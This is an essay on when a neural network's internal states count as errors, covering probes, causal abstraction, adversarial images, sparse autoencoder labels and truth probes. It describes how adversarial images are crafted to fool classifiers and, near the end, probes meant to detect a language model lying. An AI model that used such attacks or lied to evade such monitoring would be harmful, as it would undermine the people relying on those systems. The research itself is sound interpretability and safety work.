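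John gives the example of a network that generates images by removing noise from a picture. Suppose one of its features represents horses, and a noisy picture of a cow at night activates that feature, so the network turns the picture into a horse. A researcher looking for a feature that is active when, and only when, a horse is present would reject this one. The researcher might call it *polysemantic*, the field's word for a feature with several meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong.

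Steve finds errors harder to identify in a language model. If a model outputs that the earth is flat, readers can call this false, as they would an error in Wikipedia. But the sentence may still be a good prediction of the next words. Steve wants an account of error in which a state is wrong by the system's own standard, not just by a reader's.

### What would make the response an error?

John and Steve discuss a solution based on Ruth Millikan's theory of function. In John's version, a feature represents horses if training has optimised it, even if imperfectly, to be active when horses are present. Researchers would then have to study the training pressures as well as the finished network. John offers this as evidence that the problem isn't hopeless, since it allows for error, but he doesn't claim that it is the right solution.

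In the comments, one reader objected that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one, and suggested looking at future selection instead. Suppose a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns," and the person stops making the mistake. On this view, the response was a malfunction because it was going to be selected against. But then whether tonight's response was an error depends on whether a friend comes along later. Defenders of theories that rely on past selection can also reply, as they do for frogs that had never met a pellet, that only the horses explain why selection kept the response.

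Another reader would judge the response by the predictions it leads to. If someone confidently expected to see a horse when a torch was switched on, and then saw a cow, they were wrong. If they thought brown fur and black-and-white patches were equally likely, their state may have meant "horse or cow at night". Researchers could apply this test to John's image generator, because the finished picture shows what the network has filled in.

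However, a confident prediction doesn't always reveal which content a state has. In the earlier record of 1,000 encounters, 500 of the 520 animals that triggered R were horses. A person whose R meant "horse or cow at dusk" should therefore also be about 96 per cent confident that the animal is a horse, unless they took the light into account. They would be just as surprised by the cow as someone whose R meant "horse", even though their R was true.

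Two further objections concern the features. Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to break activations down into many separate parts. If a "cat" feature found this way also responds to raccoons, the original network may be confusing the two animals, or the autoencoder may have introduced the confusion, which one reader calls mismeasurement. And even if the network's own cat detector responds to raccoons, later layers may correct the error.

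The other objection is that training acts on the whole network, so it may put no pressure on a single component to represent one kind of thing. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components that respond to odd disjunctions, if it had enough of them. For example, suppose one component responds to horses and submarines and another to horses and tarantulas. Only a horse activates both components. The first component isn't making a mistake when it responds to a submarine, because the network as a whole relies on its responding to both horses and submarines. A researcher therefore can't assume that every strange disjunction is an error.

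The distinction between misrepresentation and broad content matters when researchers want to repair a network. If a feature responds to both horses and cows, removing its response to cows would fix a faulty horse detector but damage a detector of large animals. Researchers don't seem to need the distinction to predict what the network will do. If the feature always leads to pictures of horses, they can predict the output without deciding whether its response to a cow was a mistake.

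### What a probe can find

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes an experimental test for misrepresentation. Her method relies on probes, the small classifiers that researchers used to read the Othello board from a network's activations. To train a probe for a property such as part of speech, a researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the activation vector for a word in each one, and labels each vector with the word's true part of speech. The probe learns to predict the label from the vector. It counts as successful if its average loss on new sentences is below some threshold.

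A successful probe sets a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the activation vector, because the probe's expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector is known. For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the vectors must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about part of speech.

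A powerful enough probe could succeed by working out the part of speech for itself or by memorising the words. Harding describes John Hewitt and Percy Liang's check for memorising, in which researchers randomly shuffle the labels among the words and train the same kind of probe again. If the new probe still succeeds, it must be memorising, because there is no longer a pattern to learn.

A probe's categories also come from the people who label the data. A probe trained on the labels "horse or cow at dusk" and "neither" would predict the disjunction from R even more accurately than a probe trained on "horse" would predict "horse".

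### Correcting a state to see what happens

Harding divides a network into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. She proposes three criteria for when the activations represent a property Z, and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete theory.

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about Z.
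2. **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent Z for some input.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. To test the other two, a researcher changes the activation vector and observes the output. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream part of the network reads the vector, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for that part. In the definitions below, g is a successful probe for Z and a plausible model of how the downstream part reads Z. Given a vector, g returns a probability for each possible label. Each condition must hold for every such g. An intervention, a, replaces h(s) with a new vector, a(h(s)).

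H stands for uncertainty, as before. The definitions also need a measure of how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p. Harding uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p / q),

which adds up the terms for all the labels and is zero when p and q are the same.

| Intervention | Condition | Effect on the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))) | They become less certain about Z |
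| Modify, towards probabilities q | D(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g(h(s))) | Their predictions move closer to q |
| Correct | The condition for "modify", where q is the true label distribution | Their predictions move closer to the truth |

Each intervention must also meet a *control condition*, which requires it to leave other properties alone. For every other property Y, and every successful and plausible probe for Y,

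D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0.

The network uses information about Z if ablating that information makes its output worse in an expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a language model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it was using information about whether the subject is singular, ablating that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50 per cent. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output might be worse, but the change would have nothing to do with number.

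Similarly, the vector misrepresents Z if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. Harding imagines testing this on a version of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose the probes give the probabilities below. The last two columns are in bits, and the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1.

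| Activation vector | Noun | Verb | Uncertainty | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| After an ablation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After a correction | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

If the correction makes BERT assign a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the researcher's explanation passes the test. If it doesn't, the mistake may have another source, such as BERT treating "danced" as a verb that can't take an object.

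The middle row shows a weakness in the definition. The ablation reduces the divergence from 3.32 bits to 1.00, so it also meets the condition for a correction. BERT's answer might then improve only because the vector indicates a verb less strongly, not because it now indicates a noun. A researcher can address this by editing the vector until the probes' output almost matches the truth, as in the last row.

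No one can check every probe or control for every other property, so Harding suggests training several probes and controlling for the properties that appear in plausible rival explanations. Existing techniques only approximate her interventions. One repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes whatever the probe relied on, but a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards. Another replaces the vector for "waltzes" with one from a sentence where the word has a different role. Harding objects that this assumes the network represents the second sentence correctly, which a researcher would also need to establish.

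### Who supplies the right answers?

The test presupposes a task, with a measure of how good each output is, and a true label for every input. Harding says she stipulates the task to avoid the question of what connects a network's states with the world. This causes no problem for "waltzes", since everyone agrees that the word is a noun and that the sentence is grammatical. But the right label for the cow at dusk is in dispute.

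The horse classifier described earlier gave R a value of 0.95 for a cow at dusk, the same as for a horse in daylight. Suppose a researcher tests R for the property "horse", taking the task to be finding horses. The cow's true label is "not horse", so a correction lowers R. This improves the output by changing it to "not horse", so R misrepresented the cow. Now suppose the researcher tests the same classifier for "horse or cow at dusk", for a farmer who wants to bring both in for the night. R already matches the true label, and lowering it would make the output worse.

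The control condition causes a further problem. Correcting R for "horse" must leave the probes for other properties unchanged, and "horse or cow at dusk" is another property. But R is a single number, and high values of R correlate with both properties. Any change to R that lowered the probes' confidence in "horse" would also lower their confidence in "horse or cow at dusk". So a researcher who controls for the disjunction can't correct R, and one who doesn't has excluded the rival content without testing it. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated in this way, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

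The test is more useful for locating an error once people agree that one occurred. It could distinguish a network that represents "waltzes" as a verb from one that goes wrong at a later step, which nobody could do from the output alone.

### When a network almost follows an algorithm

A single state is often easier to interpret as part of a larger calculation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Their answer uses *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal system and a simpler one. Researchers translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and changes to the network into changes to those variables. The network implements the algorithm if

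τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(i))

for every change i that the translation covers, where τ translates states and ω translates changes. In other words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. Two identical diamonds next to a smiling face and a frowning one should get "no". A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes are the same, B₂ is 1 if the expressions are the same, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Geiger and others had earlier found this algorithm in a trained network. No separate groups of nodes corresponded to the two variables, so they had to rotate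 the activation space and look for directions in it.

A researcher can check whether some state of the network corresponds to B₂ by running the network on a smile and a frown, but replacing that state with the one that two smiles produce. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should switch.

Geiger and colleagues then consider a network that almost implements the algorithm. Suppose that when the first face smiles and the second frowns, the network enters the state it normally enters when the expressions match, and so gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that this state misrepresents the expressions as the same. Each shape and each face has two possible values, so there are 16 possible inputs, and four of them contain this pair of faces.

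| Algorithm | B₂ is 1 when | Answers that match the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The expressions are the same | 12 of 16 |
| Exact | The expressions are the same, or the first face smiles and the second frowns | 16 of 16 |

The exact algorithm fits the network perfectly, for the same reason that "horse or cow at dusk" fits the record of what triggered R. Geiger and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, the network implements the exact algorithm and not the simple one. If the exact algorithm determines what the state means, the state is never wrong. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on prioritizing some algorithms over others that may be more accurate.

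They mention two possible reasons for preferring the simple algorithm. The first is that a larger system containing the network may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the simple algorithm an ideal towards which the network moves. This resembles the reader's suggestion about future selection, but it relies on a tendency the system already has, so it doesn't depend on whether a correction ever takes place.

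Second, simpler algorithms may be better at predicting what a network will do. Suppose researchers replace the faces with arrows that point up or down. If the network processes the arrows in the same way as the faces, the simple algorithm applies to the new task, but the exception about smiles and frowns doesn't cover arrows. If the network then makes no mistakes with the arrows, that justifies preferring the simple algorithm. If it fails with arrows altogether, the state represents sameness only within a limited range, if at all. Researchers can therefore choose between algorithms partly by experiment, although they still have to decide which new tasks count.

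The result also depends on which translations researchers allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Sutter and others that, under modest assumptions, a network implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs if any translation is allowed. In practice, Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such translations. The proof doesn't cover the simple algorithm above, because that algorithm's answers differ from the network's in four cases, but it does cover any number of algorithms that reproduce the network's mistakes by different internal steps. Many researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which excludes the more contrived ones. Geiger and colleagues think the appropriate restriction may depend on the kind of system and the kind of task.

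### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Researchers in different fields don't always mean the same thing by "representation", and on some uses of the word an internal state can't be wrong. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels at which people use the word. One of their examples is a human brain region that responds to faces. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that it responds in exactly the same way to objects that look like faces, such as electrical sockets.

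| Level | What makes a state a representation | The response to a socket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It carries information | Correct, because the state represents "face or face-like object" |
| 2 | Its information is useful for some goal, or in a format that the system could use | An error, if the goal is to recognise people |
| 3 | The system actually uses it | An error, if it leads the person to act as though a face were there |

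Machine-learning researchers often work at the first level, where any state that depends on the input counts as a representation of it. The second level makes room for error by adding an assumption about the system's goals or about format. In the case of format, the brain region might respond slightly differently to faces and sockets, but in a way that a simple decoder can't separate, so it mistakes some sockets for faces. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the second level offers no way to settle disagreements about which goals matter.

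At the third level, researchers start from a particular failure, such as a hand that grasps at empty air, and look for the state that caused it. Baker and colleagues point out that the fault may instead lie in how the system uses the state, which they call "misuse". For example, people who put on prism glasses, which distort the apparent position of things, at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual systems still contain usable information about where the object is, but that information no longer guides the hand correctly. Harding's test can help identify misuse in a network. If the probes already give the true label, the state needs no correction and the fault must lie further downstream, unless the probes decode the vector differently from the rest of the network.

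In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that the possibility of error shouldn't be a criterion for representation. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in relation to it, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

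Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representations to explain failure as well as success. Yetman replies that neither accurate representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. A driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but always holds it the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who never leaves the highways will do as well with a map that is correct only about the highways as with a perfect map.

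These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't show that a representation can be incapable of error. The second example even requires the map to be wrong about the smaller streets. They seem to me to count more heavily against Harding's test, on which a vector misrepresents a property *if and only if* correcting it improves the output. Correcting the map's errors about those streets would not help the driver on the highway. If a network contained two errors that cancelled out, correcting one would even make its output worse. So while an improvement is good evidence of misrepresentation, the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

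Harding could answer that misrepresentation is relative to a task, and that the small streets are irrelevant to driving on highways. Yetman rejects this relativity, because having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other. This demand is reasonable, but Yetman's own conditions don't decide between rival contents. In the horse classifier, R carries information about horses and about horses or cows at dusk, and it helps produce reliable behaviour in relation to both. R seems to meet all four conditions with either content.

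### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers take a more practical approach and check whether an input resembles the training data. They call an input that doesn't *out-of-distribution*. A detector scores each input for how unusual it is and flags those that score above some threshold. It might flag the cow at dusk, since the classifier's training photographs were all taken in daylight, but an input can be unusual whether or not the response to it is wrong. The table assumes that R means "horse" and responds strongly to all four photographs.

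| Photograph | Unlike the training photographs? | R's response |
|---|---|---|
| Horse in daylight | No | Correct |
| Donkey in daylight, perfectly disguised as a horse | No | Error |
| Horse at dusk | Yes | Correct |
| Cow at dusk | Yes | Error |

A detector that measured brightness would flag both photographs taken at dusk, including the one in which R is right. It would pass the disguised donkey, which looks just like the horses in the training set. Changing what the detector measures doesn't remove the difficulty. A detector that measured only the inputs to the classifier's node would pass the cow at dusk as well, because the cow gives the node the same inputs as a horse in daylight.

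The detector also can't establish what R means. If R means "horse or cow at dusk", R's response to the cow is correct, but the photograph is equally unlike the training set whichever meaning R has. Harding treats a change in the inputs as one possible source of misrepresentation, although she notes that defenders of theories like Karen Neander's usually don't.

If researchers locate a variable such as B₂ using a narrow set of examples, the same state may not play that role for unfamiliar inputs. A 2025 study by Huang and others gives some reason for optimism. According to Geiger and colleagues, it found that locating such variables, using only linear translations, helps predict how a language model will behave on new versions of a task, including versions on which other prediction methods could fail. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might receive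 prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it matches the new input to an algorithm it already has.

That is more informative than a warning that the currency is unusual, because it helps separate the unfamiliar inputs a model will handle correctly from those it won't. But the researchers could score the predictions only because nobody disputes whether one number lies between two others. To use the same method on the cow at dusk, they would first have to decide whether "horse" was the wrong answer.

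## Are a network's unexpected activations errors?

Real networks often respond much as the horse classifier does to the cow at dusk. An image classifier may label a panda a gibbon after invisible changes to the picture, and an agent that learned to collect a coin may run straight past it. Such a response may be an error, or the state behind it may have disjunctive or indeterminate content. Researchers may also have given the state the wrong name, in which case only their label is wrong.

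### Horses labelled as ships

An *adversarial image* is one that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker works out how the classifier's output depends on each pixel, then changes the pixels in the direction that favours the wrong label. A limit keeps the changes small. With a limit of 4/255, for example, each pixel's brightness can change by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

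Many researchers thought adversarial images exposed glitches in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with particular labels but make no sense to people. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps. They call the faint patterns *non-robust features*, where "feature" means a property of images, not a state inside the network.

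In their definition, y is 1 for photographs in a class and −1 for others, and f(x) is the strength of a pattern in photograph x. The pattern is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is also robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every photograph. Suppose a pattern's strength averages 0.2 in photographs of ships and −0.2 in the rest, so the average of y × f(x) is 0.2. An attacker who can shift the strength by 0.5 in each photograph can lower the average to −0.3, and the pattern then indicates the wrong class.

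To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that include horses and ships.

1. They trained a classifier in the usual way.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the photograph the new label, so that what looked like a horse might now carry the label "ship".
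4. They trained a second classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In another version, the new label depended on the old one, so every horse received the same wrong label. They also repeated both versions with a set of larger photographs, Restricted ImageNet.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
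|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels that depend on the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because the visible shapes there were misleading. If every horse in the training set were labelled "ship", a classifier that relied on shape would call every ordinary horse a ship. Yet the second classifier was right 43.7 per cent of the time.

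Eric Wallace objected that the second classifier was learning from the first, which had seen correct labels and had guided the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the hidden patterns could have carried the information from one classifier to the other. Visible shapes may have carried a little information when the labels were random, but in the other version of the experiment, relying on the shapes would have led the second classifier to the wrong labels.

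### Hidden patterns and blind spots

Some adversarial images don't depend on hidden patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with similar results (62.0 and 33.4 per cent). They also looked for *adversarial bugs*, images that exploit a weakness in just one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights. Networks trained in the same way tend to learn the same patterns, so an image that contains a ship's hidden pattern should affect all of them, while a bug should affect only the network it was made for.

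Crawford and colleagues measured how far an alteration to an image moved the average output of the four other networks, then divided this by the typical difference between those networks' outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. If a picture of a horse is altered so that the classifier labels it a ship, a score near 1 means that the other networks' outputs for the altered and original pictures differ about as much as their outputs for a ship and a horse. When changes were limited to 1/255, the score was below 0.1 for 64.3 per cent of the successful attacks, which suggests that most of them were bugs. When the limit was 8/255, the score was below 0.1 for only 0.2 per cent.

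Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made a set of images designed not to affect the other networks, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them, as they had done with the training images. The attacked network then gave 85.7 per cent of them their original, correct labels. After the same changes, 95.1 per cent of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label. A classifier trained on the bugs, with random new labels, scored only 11.3 per cent on ordinary photographs, little better than guessing.

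These results help show what the classifier's internal states might mean. In the table, S is the state that leads the classifier to output "ship".

| Image | If S means "ship" | If S means "ship's hidden pattern" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ship | True | True |
| Horse altered to contain the pattern | False | True |
| Horse altered to exploit a blind spot | False | False |

The second row resembles the case of the frog and the pellet, because the altered horse really has the pattern, just as the pellet is small, dark and moving. On Shea's theory, S means "ship", because training rewarded the output "ship" for photographs of ships and the pattern helped only because it occurred in them. Someone who extended Neander's reasoning from frogs to classifiers might say that S means the pattern, or "ship's shape or hidden pattern", since S responds to both. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that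 the response isn't just noise, but it doesn't show which of these contents is right.

The case in the third row is more like the electrode that sets off the frog's snap signal. Nothing in the photograph makes any of these contents true, so S is in error. The blind spot played no part in the success that training rewarded, which counts against adding "or any image in the blind spot" to the content. The evidence for error therefore seems strongest for bugs, although Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of image. Their method also assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same patterns, which may not hold for every task.

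### Real properties or artefacts?

Even if S means "ship's hidden pattern", that pattern may not be worth representing. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that researchers had overlooked a possibility between a real pattern and random noise. He called it an *artefact*, a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. An artefact can mislead people who don't know how it arises but still inform those who do. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as it passes a listener. A naive listener may think the horn itself has changed, but forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast weather is approaching.

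Buckner also thought that some hidden patterns might be real properties that people can't perceive. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes and can see stark contrasts in plumage that looks bland to most people. A classifier might similarly detect real properties that we can't, in which case our failure to see them would be no reason to call its strange classifications errors.

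He connected this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", just as the classifier's daylight photographs fit "horse or cow at dusk" as well as "horse". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had shaped us to notice properties worth tracking, which gives us some reason to trust our preferences. Buckner pointed out that the properties we fail to notice could still be useful.

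He suggested that one way to identify an artefact is to study the same data with several methods and see whether the same pattern keeps appearing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of images containing only the hidden patterns and another containing only the robust ones, which people can usually recognise. They trained networks on each set by four methods, three of which don't use labels, and tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. A score of 1 means the set was as useful as the original photographs.

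On CIFAR-10, the robust patterns scored at least 0.79 with every training method, while the hidden ones fell to 0.31 with the worst. On another collection, Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest scores were 0.67 for the robust patterns and 0.13 for the hidden ones. Li and colleagues conclude that hidden patterns are shortcuts that suit one method of training. They had extracted both kinds from networks trained with labels, so that alone can't explain why the hidden patterns scored lower. The result counts against the idea that hidden patterns are properties any good observer would find. But it doesn't prove that they are unreal, since a property can be real even if some observers can't detect it, as with the colours of a bird that humans can't see.

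Hidden patterns also matter in medicine. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, adapted the experiment with random labels to five sets of medical images. A network trained only on hidden patterns scored 81.6 per cent at telling whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia, where guessing would give 50. They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attacks, which rely mainly on robust patterns. On retinal scans, the scores were as follows.

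| Network | Ordinary scans | Scans with added noise, blur and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Trained to resist attacks | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Mouton and colleagues conclude that whether a network should rely on hidden patterns depends on the intended use. But their results don't determine what the network's states mean. If a state means that the retina is diseased, blurring the scan causes many errors. If it means that a hidden pattern is present, blurring may only remove the pattern, and the state could still represent the scan correctly even though the diagnosis is wrong.

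### Pictures that nobody can tell apart

An adversarial image often looks exactly like the original. Kamberov shows in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* that for some categories, no classifier can always give two such images the same label, even though that may seem to be what a good classifier should do. One of his examples uses Weber's law, which says that people notice a change only if it exceeds a fixed proportion of the starting amount.

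Suppose brightness runs from 1 to 100 and people can't detect a change of less than 10 per cent. Then 49 steps, each too small to notice, lead from the darkest light to the brightest. A classifier that labels the darkest light "dusk" and the brightest "day" must, at some step, give different labels to two lights that look the same. More training can change where this happens but can't prevent it. Kamberov says that such a classification problem isn't well defined.

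Here vagueness is a better explanation than error. The two lights are borderline cases of dusk, so it is unclear whether either answer is wrong. But vagueness doesn't explain the more famous adversarial images, such as the picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a small change to the pixels. The animal in the picture isn't a borderline case of a gibbon, even after the change.

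### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain adversarial images by the way networks store information. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the network may need to represent many more than n properties. If most of these properties are absent from most inputs, the network can still give each its own direction, as long as the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this *superposition*. Several directions may partly line up with the same neuron, so it can respond to several unrelated properties.

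Superposition also causes interference. If one property is present with strength a, a second property's direction seems to be active with strength a × c, where c is the overlap between the two directions. Networks can learn thresholds below which they ignore such signals. Suppose the horse direction overlaps by 0.05 with each of many others and has a threshold of 0.3. One unrelated property at full strength adds only 0.05, which has no effect. But twenty unrelated properties at half strength add

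20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5,

which exceeds the threshold, so the horse feature becomes active when there is no horse. An attacker can aim for exactly such a combination.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks that had to store 100 properties in 20 neurons. Making each property rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Training networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in a larger image classifier, but they found indirect signs that versions trained to resist attacks had less of it. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial images and may be the main one.

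Interference seems to be a clear case of misrepresentation. Training kept the horse direction because it helped with horses, despite the interference. Geiger and colleagues suggested that a system's tendency to correct a response can be a reason to count it as an error. The threshold is further evidence because a network that learns to ignore weak signals in the horse direction has such a tendency, and the attack works by pushing the signal past the threshold.

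The neuron that responds to both horses and submarines is a different case. If the network uses directions in activation space rather than single neurons to represent things, the neuron has no content of its own. In that case, a researcher who names it "horse neuron" and calls its response to submarines an error has labeled the wrong thing.

### Features that don't match their names

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the right directions by rebuilding a network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. A language model then reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description, which becomes the feature's intended label. Researchers check the label by using it to predict which other texts activate the feature. *Precision* is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and *recall* is the share of texts activating the feature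 that fit the label.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the labels had an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. If a feature with these scores responds to 100 texts, its label covers 64 of them, along with about 11 texts that don't activate the feature. Someone who trusted the label would count the other 36 responses as errors, but many of them probably reflect faults in the label. The study attributes the missed responses to how the labels were made, since they were based on the texts that activated each feature most strongly, while the test included weaker responses.

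Labels can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the data, a labeller will write "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score on the usual test. As with the classifier's daylight photographs, the examples fail to separate the candidates, but here the examples are the researcher's. In an informal check of some real features, about half had almost perfect labels and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees.

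Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that didn't activate on texts written to fit the label. It turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *SAGE* (2025), a feature with the vague label "multithreading synchronization" responded to locks in several programming languages but not to a sentence about turning the lock on a door. The door sentence wasn't a missed case, because "lock" means something else in program code. In both cases, more tests corrected the label, and there was no need to suppose that the network had made a mistake.

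### What a feature misses

Other studies look for features that fail to respond when they apparently should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did this without using written labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for 10 new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. In a sample from an autoencoder with about a million features, they judged 1,347 features easy to interpret. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

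The new texts seem to have been good matches. Of those that had failed to activate a feature, people who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79 per cent indistinguishable from the feature's usual triggers, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated one. The sample may make the autoencoder look better than it is, though, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that didn't respond reliably to shortened texts, which excluded most of the original 10,000.

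One known cause of missed cases is *absorption*. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that responds to most words starting with S but not to "short". The network still has the missing information, since it can spell "short" and a probe can read the first letter from its activations. The autoencoder has a separate feature for "short", which also partly encodes that the word starts with S. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so it does better using one feature for both purposes. *SAEBench* (2025) warns that a feature might respond to 95 per cent of words starting with S and arbitrarily miss the rest.

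Larger autoencoders don't solve the problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that absorption increases as autoencoders gain features and use fewer at a time. In some autoencoders that used very few features at a time, the features for a letter responded to only 9 to 70 per cent of the words beginning with that letter, and no other feature had absorbed the rest. Tian and colleagues also found that features in larger autoencoders missed more of the matching texts on average.

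The feature's inactivity on "short" doesn't seem to be an error. An inactive feature isn't tokened, so it can't misrepresent anything unless its inactivity itself means "doesn't start with S". Even if it does mean that, nothing has gone wrong by the standard of either training history. The network learned to predict text, and it handles "short" correctly. The autoencoder learned to rebuild the network's activations with few features, and leaving this one inactive helped it do so. The feature's content seems to be something like "starts with S, with certain exceptions", and "starts with S" is the researcher's shorter name for it.

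The same reasoning is less secure for Tian and colleagues' features, because nobody knows why most of them fail to activate on the matching texts. The features may have narrow contents that people can't see in the examples, or the autoencoder may have learned poor directions.

### True or commonly believed?

Researchers have also trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, partly in the hope of detecting when the model is lying. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two such methods and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, probes that worked on simple factual statements did badly on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that even a more successful probe might be tracking a related property, such as whether a statement is commonly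 believed.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark replied later that year in *The Geometry of Truth*. Using clear, simple statements, they found that probes trained on one topic often worked on very different ones, and that including opposite statements in the training set helped. They also intervened on the activations, as Harding recommends, and made models treat false statements as true and vice versa, which is evidence that the models use the information the probes found. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

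In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why negation causes trouble. They found that models' activations vary along one direction that separates true statements from false ones in general, and another that reverses when a statement is negated.

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | − | − |
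| Paris is not in France | − | + |
| Paris is not in Japan | + | − |

Training a probe on the first two statements doesn't favor either direction. If the probe weights both equally, their contributions cancel out in the last two rows. The mistake is then in calling it a "truth probe", and the model may represent all four statements correctly.

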